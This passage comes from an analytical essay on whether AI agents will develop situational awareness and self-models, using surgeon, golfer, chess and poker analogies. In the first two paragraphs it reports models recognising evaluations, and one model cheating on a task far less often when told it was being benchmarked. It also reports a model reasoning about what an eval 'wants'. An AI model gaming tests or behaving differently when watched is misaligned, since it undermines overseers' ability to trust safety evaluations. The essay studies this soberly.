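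The growing ability of models to recognise tests is some evidence for his second and third reasons. Developers have little to gain from this ability, because a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test makes their safety tests less reliable. Yet when *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether records came from tests or real use, all of them did well above chance, and within each closed family, the newest model did best. Given a random test record and a random record of real use, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

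A model can classify a record of a test without recognising that it is being tested itself, just as an animal can recognise an animal in a mirror without recognising itself. But some models also act on the fact that they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measured its behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. This was a quick test of a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, Fable 5.2 seems to have used a fact about its situation to decide what to do, and Carlsmith's definition requires a system to use such facts as well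 as have them.

### A warning about arguments from people

Carlsmith also warns against arguing for strategic awareness on the grounds that if humans use a certain ability to do a task, AI will need it too. He thinks this kind of reasoning has a "quite poor" record. Self-driving cars in 2021, for instance, worked without much of a human driver's broad understanding of what is going on. The program AlphaStar played the computer game StarCraft well, but it was unclear whether it did any of the high-level planning that people might have expected the game to require.

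The warning weakens the argument based on the surgeon. She needs to know who supervises her, but a research agent might need only a rule that sends certain requests to a certain address. It would then follow the right procedure without understanding that it had a supervisor.

The argument from the golfer goes the other way, from the fact that people do a task without a certain ability to the conclusion that AI will too. Chess gives us good reason to distrust this. Julio Kaplan played well with little chance to calculate, but the classic chess programs beat people by examining millions of positions a second. People couldn't play that way, so programmers could learn little from human play about which method would win. If self-monitoring is difficult for people and easy for machines, AI agents might do a lot of it.

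The golfer's argument is still right that if people really can do a task without an explicit self-model, the task doesn't strictly require one, however AI ends up doing it. The surgeon's example, by contrast, doesn't prove that surgery requires situational facts, because a different kind of surgeon might manage without them. But neither example shows what AI agents are likely to know. The evidence from AI itself is much better for that, and it suggests that an agent that has read much of the internet and works on long projects among people will probably know the main facts about its situation, and that developers would have to give up something useful to prevent this.

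### Dealing with people who have a view of you

Another argument for self-models relies less on how people happen to do things. What others do often depends on what they think of you, so predicting them requires considering how they see you. Suppose a research agent asks a laboratory for unpublished data. The laboratory's answer will depend on whom it thinks the agent works for and whether it expects the agent to keep a promise of secrecy. If the agent makes that promise, the laboratory may wonder why. To negotiate well, the agent therefore needs a model of the laboratory that includes the laboratory's model of the agent.

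According to the social brain hypothesis, human intelligence evolved largely to deal with social problems like this. Something similar may happen to language models because developers reward them for answers that people like, so it helps a model to predict what people expect of it. In one *SayDo* test, a model suspected that it was in an evaluation and considered that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured, basing its choice partly on a guess about what someone else expected of it.

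Not every contest requires this. Chess players both see the whole board, so a program can choose a strong move by working out its opponent's best replies, without considering what the opponent thinks of it. Poker is different because the cards are hidden. Suppose that a player on the last round has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The pot contains 100 chips, and she bets another 100. Her opponent can pay 100 to see her cards. If a share *b* of her bets are bluffs, he wins 200 chips with probability *b* and loses 100 with probability 1 − *b*. On average, paying gains him

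200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 300*b* − 100 chips.

This is zero when *b* is one third. An opponent who knows her habits should always pay to see her cards if she bluffs more often than that, and always fold if she bluffs less often. To play well against him, she has to consider the cards she holds and also get right how often she would bet with cards she doesn't hold, because he is trying to estimate that frequency.

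A poker program could learn the right proportion of bluffs from millions of practice games without ever representing it as a fact about itself. A customer service system could likewise learn that polite requests work without considering how it comes across. So success with other people doesn't prove that an agent has an explicit self-model, just as a good putt doesn't prove that a golfer can describe her stroke.

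Habits of this kind are least reliable in new situations. Suppose someone pretending to be an AI agent tricked the laboratory into giving away its data last week. A request that would normally succeed will now look suspicious, and the agent can foresee this only if it understands that the laboratory will see it as another AI agent. Even Byrnes's oracle might predict that the laboratory would refuse a request from "the AI in Mexico", but to decide whether to send the request itself or ask a human colleague to send it, the agent has to know that it is that AI.

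The social argument therefore gives a good reason to expect agents that deal with people in unfamiliar circumstances to know facts about their situation and something about their own behaviour. It gives almost no reason to expect them to know the mechanisms behind that behaviour. The laboratory cares whether the agent will keep the data secret, but not which internal calculations would lead it to do so.
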